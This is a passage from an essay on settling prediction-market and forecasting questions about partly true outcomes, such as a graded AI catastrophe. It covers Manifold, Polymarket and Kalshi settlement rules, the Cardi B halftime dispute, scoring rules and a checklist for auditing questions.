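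However, a creator who can choose any percentage can also cheat by shifting it. A creator with 1,000 yes shares gains an extra M$250 by ruling 75 per cent instead of 50. Manifold's *Community FAQ* (2022) allowed creators to bet on their own questions, and the site did not enforce correct resolutions at the time. The creator of the aliens question could have cited an odd light in the sky to justify a ruling of 20 per cent yes.

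### When the percentage is a probability

Manifold calls a percentage resolution "PROB", short for probability, and its software also calls it "MKT", for market. Neither name suggests a degree of truth, and creators have used the option for several purposes. Some used it for questions about quantities, such as how many subscribers a newsletter would gain. If a creator sets a scale from 0 to 1,000 new subscribers and the newsletter gains 300, the question resolves at 30 per cent even though no claim is partly true.

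Reeves also recommends resolving a question to a percentage in a case where nothing partly happened. Someone deciding whether to buy a virtual-reality headset posts a question on a prediction market about whether they would be happy with it. If the market price is low, they won't buy the headset, and the answer will never be known. Voiding the question in that case would discourage sceptics from betting, because they would lose money if they were wrong and earn nothing if they were right and the low price prevented the purchase. Reeves therefore suggests settling at the market price when there is no purchase. A settlement at 10 per cent would record the traders' credence that the person would have been happy with the headset, rather than how happy they were.

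An unfinished game raises the same issue. Suppose rain ends a baseball game early and the platform has to settle a question about who won. If the scores are level, it could pay 0.50 to each side. If one team leads by three runs in the seventh inning, it could look up how often teams with such a lead go on to win, and pay 0.90 if they do so 90 per cent of the time. Mathematicians know this as the problem of points, which Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat discussed in 1654. They proposed dividing the stakes according to each player's chance of winning had the game continued.

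That is a fair way to divide the stakes, but 0.90 is not the degree to which the leading team won. The team did not win, and the score is not in doubt. Some people would prefer to pay the last market price, arguing that traders had already accounted for all the available information. But if trading stopped before the first pitch, that price would ignore seven innings of play, and the record of past games would be a better guide.

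A question's record should show whether the resolver's number is a degree of truth or a probability, because the two should be scored differently. If the record contains only "75%", someone who later downloads the resolved questions can't tell which it is.

Some organisers avoid fractions by applying the written criteria literally. This gives a clear answer, but it can count events that the question was not meant to cover. One question in an early Good Judgment tournament was whether there would be a violent confrontation between China and a neighbour in the South China Sea, and any fatal incident between the countries counted. The answer depended on a Chinese fisherman who fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer. The stabbing met the criterion but had little to do with military aggression, which the question was meant to forecast. Under a graded rule, the resolver could have given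 the incident a low value instead of a full yes.

### Fixed 50-50 settlements

Polymarket, a much larger prediction market where people bet real money, gives resolvers less choice. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) explains that a yes share on an ordinary question can pay out only 0, 1/2 or 1, where 1/2 is for "unknown/50–50". If AI caused a disaster that was a catastrophe to degree 0.25, resolvers could not settle the question at 0.25.

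According to Polymarket Guide's *Understanding P3*, the middle value applies when nobody can establish the answer objectively, and traders should not treat it as a compromise between two sides or a remedy for unclear wording. It is not meant for half-true claims, nor is it a considered estimate of probability. If the available evidence made a yes 90 per cent likely but nobody could verify it, the share would still pay 0.50.

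*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part II* (2026) counts how often resolvers have split payouts in the payment system that Polymarket relies on. Of 1,857,116 resolved yes-or-no conditions, 29,609 (about 1.6 per cent) paid half to each side, and only 133 (roughly one in 14,000) paid any other split. The count doesn't record the reasons for payouts, so it doesn't show how many of the 50-50 cases concerned events that partly happened.

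A half payment can also be reasonable when every relevant claim is wholly true. The organisers of the 2024 World Blitz chess championship declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) points out that Polymarket's framework allowed only one outcome to count as true. Paying half on each name would have seemed natural, because both men were full champions but the payouts had to add up to 1.

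When a question contains a vague word, Polymarket's resolvers usually look for a definition. In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and many traders expected a question about a US invasion to resolve yes. Shepstone (2026), in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, reports that it resolved no because the contract required operations "intended to establish control" over territory. In ordinary English, a raid that seizes a head of state but holds no land is arguably a borderline invasion. Using the contract's definition was a defensible way to settle the question, but it gave no partial payout to traders who thought the raid was partly an invasion.

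### Whether Cardi B performed at the Super Bowl

A prominent recent dispute over a partly true claim concerned the halftime show at the Super Bowl on 8 February 2026. Before the game, Polymarket and its main American rival, Kalshi, both let people bet on who would perform alongside the singer Bad Bunny. Across all the possible performers, people wagered more than $47.3 million on Kalshi's version and more than $10 million on Polymarket's, according to the Associated Press report *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo* (Cohen, 2026).

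The rapper Cardi B appeared on a porch set with the singers Karol G and Young Miko and the actors Jessica Alba and Pedro Pascal. She danced, but Cohen reports that it was unclear whether she was singing along.

Kalshi's rules, reproduced in *Did Cardi B 'Perform' During The Super Bowl Halftime Show?* (2026), seemed to support both answers. One passage defined "performs" as including dancing, singing or working as a DJ. A later list of exclusions included dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing an instrument. More than half an hour after the show, people were still trading millions of dollars' worth of contracts on the answer, and the price was moving up and down.

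Kalshi then suspended trading and settled at the last price before the pause, paying $0.26 for each yes contract and $0.74 for each no contract. It kept none of the money. One trader complained to the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, that this settlement broke the Commodity Exchange Act. CBS News' *Dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo roils prediction markets* (2026) reports that the trader received $1,300 instead of $5,000, which matches 5,000 yes contracts at $0.26 each, and wanted the other $3,700.

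Polymarket's original rule required only that Cardi B perform "live and in person" during the show. Polymarket later added a note that taking part without singing could qualify. Front Office Sports' *Cardi B Is Cautionary Tale for Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that some traders complained that the note appeared only after the show. Under Polymarket's procedure, anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750, and others have two hours to dispute it. After a second dispute, holders of the cryptocurrency token UMA vote on the answer. Traders disputed the first proposed answer, which was yes. Polymarket eventually paid yes holders the full $1.

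Kalshi paid $0.26 for yes and Polymarket paid $1.00 on what looked like the same claim, though both had the same footage. Someone who had bought yes on Kalshi and no on Polymarket as a hedge would have collected $0.26 on the first and nothing on the second.

### What the 0.26 measured

Front Office Sports reports that Kalshi regarded the last price as the contract's "fair value". A price reflects what traders expect to be paid, and in this case they had to predict how Kalshi's staff would apply two conflicting passages. The settlement is therefore not a finding that Cardi B performed to degree 0.26, and Kalshi didn't describe it as one.

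The prices on the two platforms support this reading. After the show, the price of a yes was low on Kalshi, while Polymarket's traders were moving towards a yes. If prices measured how far Cardi B had performed, they should have been similar, because everyone had watched the same dance. The difference probably came from the two sets of rules and from what traders expected the two companies to do. DeFi Rate's *Bad Bunny First Song Odds* reports that her chances of appearing were above 60 per cent going into game day. That figure was a forecast made before there was a performance to assess.

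Kalshi also gave two different accounts of the doubt. Its settlement notice referred to ambiguity over whether Cardi B's appearance was a qualifying "performance", which sounds like doubt about what the word means. A spokesperson then told CBS News that the rules were clear and that the uncertainty was about whether she was singing or only mouthing the words. That is a question of fact, which a stage recording or Cardi B herself might have answered. A degree of truth would be a sensible response if everyone knew that she had sung one quiet line, since that could still be a borderline case of performing, but if nobody knew whether she had sung at all, the appropriate number was a credence.

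Kalshi seems to have written its rule mainly for missing facts. Kalshi's *Position Accountability and Other Rulebook Changes* (2024), a filing with the regulator, introduced a "fair payout allocation" for cases where missing data "or another contingency" leaves the answer undetermined. Kalshi's January 2025 rulebook lets the company use the last traded price in such cases, or have a committee choose an allocation if that price is unavailable or unfair. If an agency stops publishing a statistic, the last price is a reasonable estimate of what the contract was worth. It is much less suitable for settling a dispute about wording, because the price then reflects traders' guesses about the ruling it is used to decide.

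### Incentives when traders expect a price settlement

Once traders know that a platform may settle at the last price, they take this into account. Let *q* be the probability of a price settlement, *y* the probability of yes if the platform rules in the ordinary way, and *L* the last price that traders expect. Ignoring fees and risk aversion, a yes contract is worth

(1 − *q*)*y* + *qL*.

If traders expect the last price to equal the present price *P*, then *P* = (1 − *q*)*y* + *qP*, which gives *P* = *y* if *q* is less than 1. So in theory the price still reflects the chance of an ordinary yes.

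The incentive to correct a mistaken price can become very weak when the contract is likely to be settled at its market price. The expected gain from buying a yes contract and holding it is (1 − *q*)(*y* − *P*), where *q* is the probability of a price settlement, *y* is the probability that an ordinary ruling would be yes, and *P* is the current price. Suppose the price is 0.26 and a well-informed trader puts *y* at 0.80. If a price settlement is impossible, the trader expects to gain 0.54 on each contract. If it is 90 per cent likely, the expected gain is only about 0.05. If it is certain, the expected gain is zero at any price, because the contract will pay whatever price the traders reach.

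Traders can also manipulate the last price. A trader might hold 10,000 yes contracts in a market at 0.26 shortly before the platform pauses trading, then buy another 2,000 at an average of 0.33, pushing the price up to 0.40. If the platform settles at that price, the trader receives $4,800 after spending $660 on the new contracts. Without the late purchases, the trader would have received $2,600, so the purchases gain the trader an extra $1,540. The new contracts are also profitable themselves, because they settle at 0.40, above the average price the trader paid.

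This plan can fail if other traders push the price back down or the platform rules in the ordinary way. Reeves discusses a similar trick with the headset question. Someone could drive the price to 1 per cent and collect when the purchase didn't happen, but Reeves predicts that the risk of an actual purchase would deter people. Averaging the price over several hours would make manipulation more expensive. Polymarket does something like this for bets on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall, comparing time-weighted averages instead of single trades. For the halftime show, though, a long average would have mixed forecasts made before the show with guesses made afterwards about the ruling.

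A few weeks later, another Kalshi market ended in a price settlement, which the company had announced in advance. Traders were betting on whether Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader, would be out of office by a certain date. Under the rules, if Khamenei died, the contract would settle at the last price before then, so that nobody could profit from his death. Breen reports in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* that many traders still expected a yes when news of the killing spread on 28 February 2026, and kept buying until Kalshi paused the market. Kalshi applied its rule, then reimbursed all fees and net losses after an outcry. On 2 March it filed an amendment to add the death rule to its general rulebook.

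A rule like this changes what the price means, even if everybody reads it. Let *e* be the probability that the leader leaves office alive by the deadline, *d* the probability that he dies first, and *s* the probability that he stays. If traders expect the last price before a death to equal the present price, then

*P* = *e* + *dP*, so *P* = *e*/(1 − *d*) = *e*/(*e* + *s*).

With *e* = 0.1, *d* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.7, the price is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, although the probability that the office will change hands is 0.3. The price is the probability that the leader leaves, given that he doesn't die. This is sensible to measure if the platform wants to keep deaths out of the market, but an observer who took 12.5 per cent as the chance of a new leader would greatly underestimate that chance.

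The same thing would happen to a catastrophe question if the platform settled every middling disaster at the last price before it occurred. The forecaster who gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would value a yes contract at 0.1/0.8, or 0.125 again. The price would carry no information about B, because nobody could gain by predicting it. Marta, who is certain of B, would have no reason to trade. If the platform instead published a degree of 0.5 for B, the same forecaster's fair price would be 0.20, and Marta could profit by buying at any price below 0.50.

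### Partial credit for past forecasts

People who assess old forecasts also have to decide how to treat events that partly or nearly happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock faced this problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a long study of forecasts by 284 experts on politics and economics. Tetlock divided the experts by their style of thinking and found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas and are more willing to doubt them, made better forecasts than "hedgehogs", who explain events through one big idea.

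Many experts whose predictions had failed replied that they had been almost right. Some said the event had nearly happened, some that it would still happen, and others that it would have happened but for an unforeseeable shock. Tetlock tested the effect of taking these replies seriously by applying "fuzzy-set adjustments", which gave the claims some credit and so reduced the distance between forecast and outcome. Foxes used such defences less often than hedgehogs did, so the adjustments helped hedgehogs more and narrowed the gap between the two groups.

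A small example shows how much depends on the amount of credit. Suppose a hedgehog gave a probability of 0.9 that a government would fall, a fox gave 0.1, and the government survived a coup by a few hours. Here are their squared errors if the assessor counts the outcome as 0, or as something more:

| Value given to the outcome | Hedgehog, who said 0.9 | Fox, who said 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
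| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.64 |

If the outcome is given a value of 0.3, the hedgehog's disadvantage shrinks from 0.80 to 0.32. It disappears at 0.5, and above that the hedgehog looks like the better forecaster. If only the expert who complains gets the credit, the fox's score stays at 0.01 whatever the value. The hedgehog's score still improves from 0.81 to 0.36 at a value of 0.3, so making excuses would improve a person's record. With no limit on the credit, the assessor could always set the outcome equal to the forecast, and every forecast would get a perfect score.

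In most such cases, a degree of truth is the wrong kind of credit. If the government did not fall, "the government fell" is false, however close the coup came. The near miss is evidence that the chance of a successful coup had been fairly high. That might be a reason to think better of the hedgehog's 0.9, but it concerns probability rather than degree of truth. Similarly, if an expert predicted an event by 2035 and it happened in 2036, the forecast was false, although it may have come from a good understanding of the causes.

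A real degree of truth applies in cases like outcome B, where the assessor knows what happened and the word only partly fits. If an expert predicted that a country's economy would "collapse" and output fell by 12 per cent, the assessor can reasonably give the prediction partial credit without speculating about what else could have happened.

Credit for near misses should at least apply in both directions. If a government that almost fell counts as 0.3, one that fell by a single vote in parliament should count as less than 1. Experts who correctly predicted the fall have no reason to mention that they were almost wrong, so an assessor who relies on experts to report near misses will hear only from those whose forecasts failed. It would be fairer to have someone who has not seen the forecasts give each event one value, and to score everyone against it.

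### Making a partial resolution fair

A question writer can prevent much of this trouble by publishing a scale before anyone bets. The scale can be as simple as five sample disasters with values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A resolver could then compare B with the samples, and traders would know roughly what to expect. After the halftime dispute, the law firm Steptoe recommended in *It's Not on the House* that platforms test their contracts against awkward cases, such as surprise appearances and partial participation, before opening a market. Such a test should catch mistakes like Kalshi's conflicting passages on dancing. Steptoe also advised platforms to disclose in advance how they will handle ambiguity and to limit their own discretion.

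Question writers can't foresee every case, so platforms sometimes explain their rules later. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications from question creators on Polymarket. The study matched clarifications with requests for an answer in 1,711 cases, and in 1,426 of them the clarification came after the request was created but before anyone proposed an answer. Polymarket creates the request when it sets up the question, which may be long before the event, so these figures don't show how many clarifications came after the outcome was known. Clarifications made that late matter most for fairness, because each trader already knows which reading would pay them.

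The people who choose the number should have no financial stake in it, because even the defensible values for B range from 0.25 to 0.50. Polymarket's voters can hold positions in the questions they decide. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a question on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April 2025. The question had about $7 million in trading and resolved yes, although there was no qualifying agreement. According to Shepstone, one large holder cast an estimated quarter of the votes from three accounts.

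Liu and colleagues propose requiring voters to deposit at least as much as they could gain by corrupting the result, and letting a second body review disputed votes and confiscate the deposits of people who voted wrongly. In a simulation based on past Polymarket questions, 99 per cent of the questions their system accepted needed no more than about $120 in rewards for voters under the baseline assumptions. But confiscation requires a reviewer to show that a vote was objectively incorrect. A reviewer can do that when a voter reports an agreement that never existed, but hardly when the voter says 0.5 and the reviewer would have said 0.4. For graded answers, it seems better to keep people with a stake in the result off the panel.

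In contested cases, the organisers of one forecasting contest on the site Metaculus would consult at least three independent people who knew neither the organisers' hypotheses nor who the participants were. For a graded question, such judges could each choose a value on the published scale without seeing the others' answers or the market price, and the platform could use the median. A single careless or dishonest judge has less influence on the median than on the average. If three judges choose 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, for example, the median is 0.4 and the average is 0.53.

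Finally, the resolver should give reasons and separate the facts from the interpretation of "catastrophe". For B, the resolver might state that ten thousand people died, that the country recovered within a year, that the published scale assigns 0.5 to this number of deaths, and that 0.5 is a degree of truth, not an estimate of anything unknown. If a later count finds twenty thousand deaths, the resolver can correct the ruling without reopening the argument about what the word means.

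## Choosing between a graded question, thresholds, a full distribution and voiding

Suppose a forecaster gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and then B happens, killing ten thousand people. The forecast's score depends on how the question writer chose beforehand to handle such an outcome. A graded question resolves at B's published degree of truth, 0.5. A threshold question resolves yes if the threshold is at least a thousand deaths from an AI disaster, and no if it is at least a million. The platform could also score the forecaster's probabilities for all three outcomes, or void the question if the outcome is borderline.

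### One forecast under five designs

The forecaster holds the same beliefs throughout and reports them honestly. Lower scores are better:

| Design | Forecast | Score in A | Score in B | Score in C | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.141 | 0.766 | 0.072 |
| Low threshold | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| High threshold | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
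| Whole distribution | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.321 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Void in B | 0.059 | 0.003 | none | 0.886 | 0.055 if not voided |

The score for the whole distribution is the ranked probability score, which *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) describes as the Brier score applied to cumulative probabilities. The forecaster gave a probability of 0.80 that things would go no further than A, but they went further, so the first squared error is 0.80² = 0.64. The forecaster gave a probability of 0.95 that things would go no further than B, which was right, so the second is (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025. The score is their average, 0.321. The two squared errors are also the scores on the two threshold questions.

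The forecaster gave a 95 per cent chance to A or B, which the high threshold groups together, but only 20 per cent to B or C, which the low threshold groups together. The same beliefs therefore look excellent under the high threshold and poor under the low one, though neither score shows that the forecaster made a mistake. Even if the three probabilities are exactly right, the expected score is 0.16 on low-threshold questions and 0.0475 on high-threshold ones. Someone who answers only questions about extreme disasters will therefore look more than three times as good as an equally skilled colleague who answers questions about lesser ones.

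Comparing people on the same question avoids that problem, but the choice of threshold can still decide who wins. Suppose a second, more worried forecaster gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40. When B happens, this forecaster scores 0.16 on either threshold question, which is better than the first forecaster's 0.64 on the low threshold but worse than the first forecaster's 0.0025 on the high one. On the graded question, the worried forecaster reports 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.40 = 0.50 and gets a perfect score of 0, even though they thought B was the least likely outcome.

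### Decisions that switch at a line

A threshold question is the best choice when a decision depends on the same threshold. If a hospital network will open its reserve wards once casualties pass two thousand, its managers need the probability of more than two thousand casualties, which they can't calculate from an expected degree of truth.

The same goes for legal duties, although legislators can change the thresholds. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) sets a threshold of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, but an earlier version of the bill set it at more than a hundred, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. An incident that kills or seriously injures seventy people would exceed the later threshold but not the earlier one. A question about "catastrophic risk as California defines it" should therefore state the number.

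Hurricane insurance is a useful comparison because it involves real money and graded harm. Jamaica buys cover through catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. When Hurricane Beryl struck in July 2024, the government declared the whole island a disaster area, but the bond paid nothing because the storm's air pressure had not fallen far enough (Fortune, *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond*, 2024). Hurricane Melissa triggered the full $150 million payout in October 2025.

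According to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026), the replacement bond pays between 30 and 100 per cent of $200 million, with larger payouts for storms with lower pressure. The bank puts the yearly chance of any payout at 3.86 per cent, the chance of a full payout at 1.08 per cent, and the expected loss at 2.48 per cent. The expected loss lies between the two probabilities for the same reason that 0.125 lies between 0.05 and 0.20 in the example.

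The scale removes only part of the jump in payout, because Jamaica still receives $60 million for a storm that barely qualifies and nothing for one that barely misses. The payout also depends on air pressure rather than damage, so the two may not match. The Casualty Actuarial Society calls this mismatch basis risk and describes it as the trade-off for fast payment. A question that grades AI catastrophes by deaths has the same weakness if the worst damage is something other than loss of life.

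### When the size of the harm matters

Some users need an estimate of how much harm to expect. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) argues that a yes-or-no forecast of a "disaster" is a poor substitute for that estimate when disasters have no typical size. He compares such a forecast to health insurance that pays the same lump sum to anyone who is "very ill".

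Two forecasters can agree on the chance of passing a threshold and still expect very different death tolls. Suppose that above a million deaths, the chance of exceeding *x* deaths falls in proportion to *x*<sup>−α</sup>. Disasters that pass a million deaths then kill α/(α − 1) million people on average. That is 1.5 million if α is 3, and about 7.7 million if α is 1.15, a value that Taleb uses in an illustration. If both forecasters put the chance of such a disaster at 5 per cent, the one who assumes the higher α expects 75,000 deaths from it and the other expects 383,000, averaging over the cases where it doesn't happen as well as those where it does.

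A graded question doesn't help here, because its degree stops rising at the upper end point. A series of questions about increasingly high death tolls works better. Taleb points out that reproducing an open-ended loss exactly would take infinitely many bets, but a planner who wants to know whether to expect thousands of deaths or millions can manage with five or six questions.

### Understanding, judging and cheating

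Thresholds are the easiest design to explain. Anyone can understand "a 20 per cent chance that an AI disaster will kill at least a thousand people", but "an expected degree of 0.125" needs a definition, and many readers will mistake it for a 12.5 per cent chance.

A short list of sample disasters with their degrees, like the one suggested earlier, makes the scale less intimidating. *Brackets are a bad way to regulate*, a forum post in favour of replacing stepped penalties with formulas, similarly recommends putting a table of sample results beside each formula. A list of sample disasters shows people how the question will resolve, but not what mixture of outcomes a forecast of 0.125 reflects, so a platform that publishes the graded forecast should publish a few threshold probabilities next to it.

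*Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) explains that precise rules usually take more work to write, while open standards take more work to interpret and apply. A published membership function is a rule, and an instruction to "let a panel decide how catastrophic it was" is a standard. In the example, there is an 85 per cent chance that the outcome will be A or C and the panel will have nothing difficult to decide, but every forecaster still has to guess beforehand what the panel would do about B. For a question with thousands of forecasters, writing the scale first is probably less work overall.

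Thresholds give people a stronger motive to tamper with the evidence. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, describes a Polymarket question on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. The rules relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank. *Mantic Monday* says that the institute's map falsely showed the town as captured a few hours before the deadline, and that the question resolved yes. The institute later called the change unapproved and dismissed a staff member.

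Suppose a trader holds 10,000 one-dollar contracts on "at least 10,000 deaths", and someone can raise the official count from 9,900 to 10,100. The change is worth $10,000 to the trader. If the contracts pay the logarithmic degree of truth instead, it is worth about $22. Grading creates a small incentive to manipulate the count at every death toll, whereas a threshold creates none when the count is far from the line, but few people would risk prosecution for $22.

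### What one disaster can teach

After B, people will want to know which forecaster was right, but they will learn less than they expect. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, considers a home win that one forecast had called certain and another had given a 90 per cent chance. The first gets the better score, but the second was the better forecast if the home team's real chance was 90 per cent, and a single match can't show whether it was.

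How strongly the disaster (B) favours one forecaster over the other depends on the probability each gave it. The first forecaster gave B 0.15 and the worried one gave it 0.20, so B favours the worried forecaster by only four to three. An uneventful period (A) would have been stronger evidence, favouring the first forecaster by two to one (0.80 to 0.40).

Reducing the outcome to a yes or no distorts this evidence. A yes on the low threshold favours the worried forecaster by three to one, because they gave it a probability of 0.60 and the first forecaster gave it 0.20. A no on the high threshold favours the first forecaster, who gave it 0.95 against the worried forecaster's 0.60. Anyone who wants to learn from a rare event should therefore collect whole distributions.

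It is less clear how to score full distributions. Wheatcroft prefers the logarithmic score, which counts only the probability given to the actual outcome, and doubts that forecasters deserve credit for giving probability to nearby outcomes. In simulated football seasons, the logarithmic score identified the perfect forecasts faster than the ranked probability score or the Brier score. That is a strong reason to use it to find out whose probabilities are accurate. The ranked probability score does give credit for closeness, and it seems more suitable for harm when users lose more by preparing for a level further from the one that occurs.

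Judging forecasts only after disasters would be a worse mistake. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecast with an "extremist" one that was always 2.5 units too high. Over all the outcomes, the average squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecast and 6.96 for the extremist. On the highest 5 per cent of outcomes alone, the extremist did better, with 1.61 against 2.12.

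The same thing happens with A, B and C. Suppose their probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 are correct, and an alarmist answers 0.5 to every graded question. Over all periods, the honest forecast of 0.125 scores 0.072 on average and the alarmist scores 0.21. If journalists check the record only after B or C, the honest forecast scores 0.30 on average and the alarmist scores 0.06.

Voiding also selects questions by their outcome, since it removes borderline disasters. As with a price settlement, the best answer is then the chance of C given that B doesn't happen, which is 0.05/0.85, or about 0.059, although the chance of B or C is 0.20. Voiding is best kept for questions whose subject no longer exists, such as a question about a company that closed before the period began.

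### Whether grading only moves the dispute

A sceptic could still object that grading doesn't settle any argument, because people who used to argue about where catastrophe begins will argue about the membership function instead. The function doesn't remove vagueness either, because "fully a catastrophe" also has borderline cases, and no particular death toll separates a nearly true claim from a fully true one.

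Lawyers have had a similar debate. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, recommends "smooth" laws, under which consequences change gradually as conduct does. Under an older American rule, injured people who were even slightly at fault could lose all their compensation. Most states now reduce the compensation according to fault, so a small error by the jury has a small effect. Eisenberg (2021), in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, agrees that smooth rules are preferable but replies that the choice of what to measure is open to dispute. Kolber concedes that this choice will sometimes be controversial, and that a sharp line can be easier for police officers to apply.

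Defenders of graded questions can use Kolber's argument to answer the sceptic. A small change in a membership function changes the payout slightly, while a small change in a threshold can reverse it. The table shows how several changes would affect the holder of 10,000 one-dollar contracts when B happens. The graded contracts use the logarithmic function with end points of a hundred and a million deaths, except where the table gives another.

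| Change to the rule | Payout before | Payout after |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold moves from 10,000 deaths to 11,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Threshold moves from 100 deaths to 50 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Upper end point moves from 1 million to 1.1 million | $5,000 | $4,949 |
| Lower end point moves from 100 to 50 | $5,000 | $5,350 |
| Straight line from 9,000 to 11,000 moves to 10,000 to 12,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
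| Logarithmic function becomes a straight line | $5,000 | $99 |

The first and third rows support the reply. Raising the threshold by a tenth costs the holder everything, while raising the upper end point by a tenth costs $51.

The other rows show where it fails. When the outcome is far from the threshold, moving the threshold makes no difference, but moving an end point of the graded function still does, so grading can create a $350 dispute where a threshold would create none. A steep function is almost a threshold, and a modest shift can remove the whole payout. The last row matters most in practice, because people who disagree about "catastrophe" may disagree about whether the hundred-thousandth death should count as much as the hundredth, and that choice changes the payout by about $4,900. They are unlikely to be disagreeing about moving an end point by a tenth.

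Scores are also sensitive to the choice of function. If the writer had chosen one that gives B 0.25 instead of 0.5, the first forecaster would have reported 0.0875 and scored 0.026 instead of 0.141. The benefit of grading disappears if somebody later applies a threshold to the degree. For example, if a relief fund pays out only when the official degree is at least 0.5, moving the upper end point to 1.1 million lowers B to 0.495 and the fund pays nothing.

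The vague edge of "fully true" causes less trouble. If the upper end point should have been 1.1 million deaths and the writer chose a million, the contract pays $10,000 instead of $9,898 for a disaster that kills a million people. The philosophical objection still stands, since a degree theory needs an account of where full truth begins, but an error of 1 per cent is tolerable in a contract.

Asking for a full distribution also requires a choice of function, because somebody has to choose a scale for the score. On a scale of deaths, with none in A and fifty million in C, the first forecaster's continuous ranked probability score after B would be about 131,000 deaths. Some 95 per cent of that would come from the small probability given to C, and hardly any from underestimating B. Meteorologists deal with this by giving some thresholds more weight than others. Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022),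 in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts*, show that weighting the thresholds is equivalent to rescaling the outcome before scoring it. A membership function is one such rescaling, and its slope at each death toll is the weight given to that threshold.

Like the ladder described earlier, a distribution over death tolls lets people who reject the official function apply their own to the same forecast.

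The reply to the sceptic holds for wide, gradual functions when people roughly agree on what to measure and on the function's shape. When they don't, grading moves the dispute to those choices, and the question writer can help most by working through the disagreement before anyone bets.

### Settling by intent or by wording

No scale covers every case, so the resolver also needs a rule for when a question's wording and purpose conflict. People who commission and read forecasts usually care about the purpose. A question about COVID-19 cases in early 2020 could turn into a forecast of how quickly a country would roll out tests. A question on whether Congress will pass one numbered bill resolves no if lawmakers put the same text into another bill. Writers can add more rules, but each addition makes the question longer and leaves new gaps. The argument for resolving by intent is that a stated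 purpose covers situations nobody thought of. Under the moderate version, the resolver relies on the purpose only when the wording is ambiguous.

Forecasters have good reason to want a question settled by its wording, which they can read before they bet. The writer's intentions may be unknown, or may change once the writer has seen the outcome. People also disagree about which wording is clear. Settling by intent works well in a small group that trusts the resolver, but much less well among thousands of strangers with money at stake.

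Two real cases show that clear wording isn't always enough. The Myrnohrad question relied on a map to show who held the town, and its rule produced a false answer after someone altered the map. *Mantic Monday* also describes a Kalshi question on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars. Kalshi used the first figure in the *New York Times*, although the newspaper published a higher one the next day. The moderate version of settling by intent wouldn't help in either case, because the wording was clear, but a rule for correcting sources would. For example, the question could require the resolver to wait a week and use the corrected figure if the source withdraws the first one. This respects the question's purpose without giving the resolver a general power to override the text.

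When harm is graded, the resolver should use the question writer's intent to decide what to count, and the published function to turn the count into a degree. If the writer wanted to measure how deadly a disaster was, the resolver can reasonably include victims whose bodies were found after the deadline. But a statement of purpose is unlikely to show whether B should count as 0.25 or 0.5.

### A checklist for auditing a question

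Bambauer, Zarsky and Mayer (2022), in *When a Small Change Makes a Big Difference*, propose auditing automated scoring systems for places where a slight change in the input has a large effect on the result. They also consider why some of these jumps may be acceptable. A question writer can do much the same before opening a question:

- **Decision.** Name someone who will use the forecast. If their decision switches at a line, ask about that line. If it depends on the amount of harm, ask about several lines.
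- **Borderline case.** Invent an outcome like B and estimate its probability. If it is negligible, a yes-or-no question will do.
- **Trial run.** Have two people settle the invented case separately, using only the written rules. If their answers differ, rewrite the rules.
- **Jumps.** Change the death toll by a tenth, then each line or end point by a tenth, and work out the new payouts. Give a reason for every large jump or remove it.
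- **Shape.** Try at least one other reasonable membership function. If B's degree changes a great deal, show forecasters both results and say which one will count.
- **Source.** Say who supplies the figures, how long the resolver will wait for corrections, and what happens if the source stops publishing.
- **Purpose.** State in one sentence what the question is meant to measure, and whether this can settle ambiguous wording.
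- **Voiding.** List the events that would void the question, and make sure that a middling disaster is not among them.
- **Label.** Record whether a fractional result is a degree of truth, a probability or a market price.
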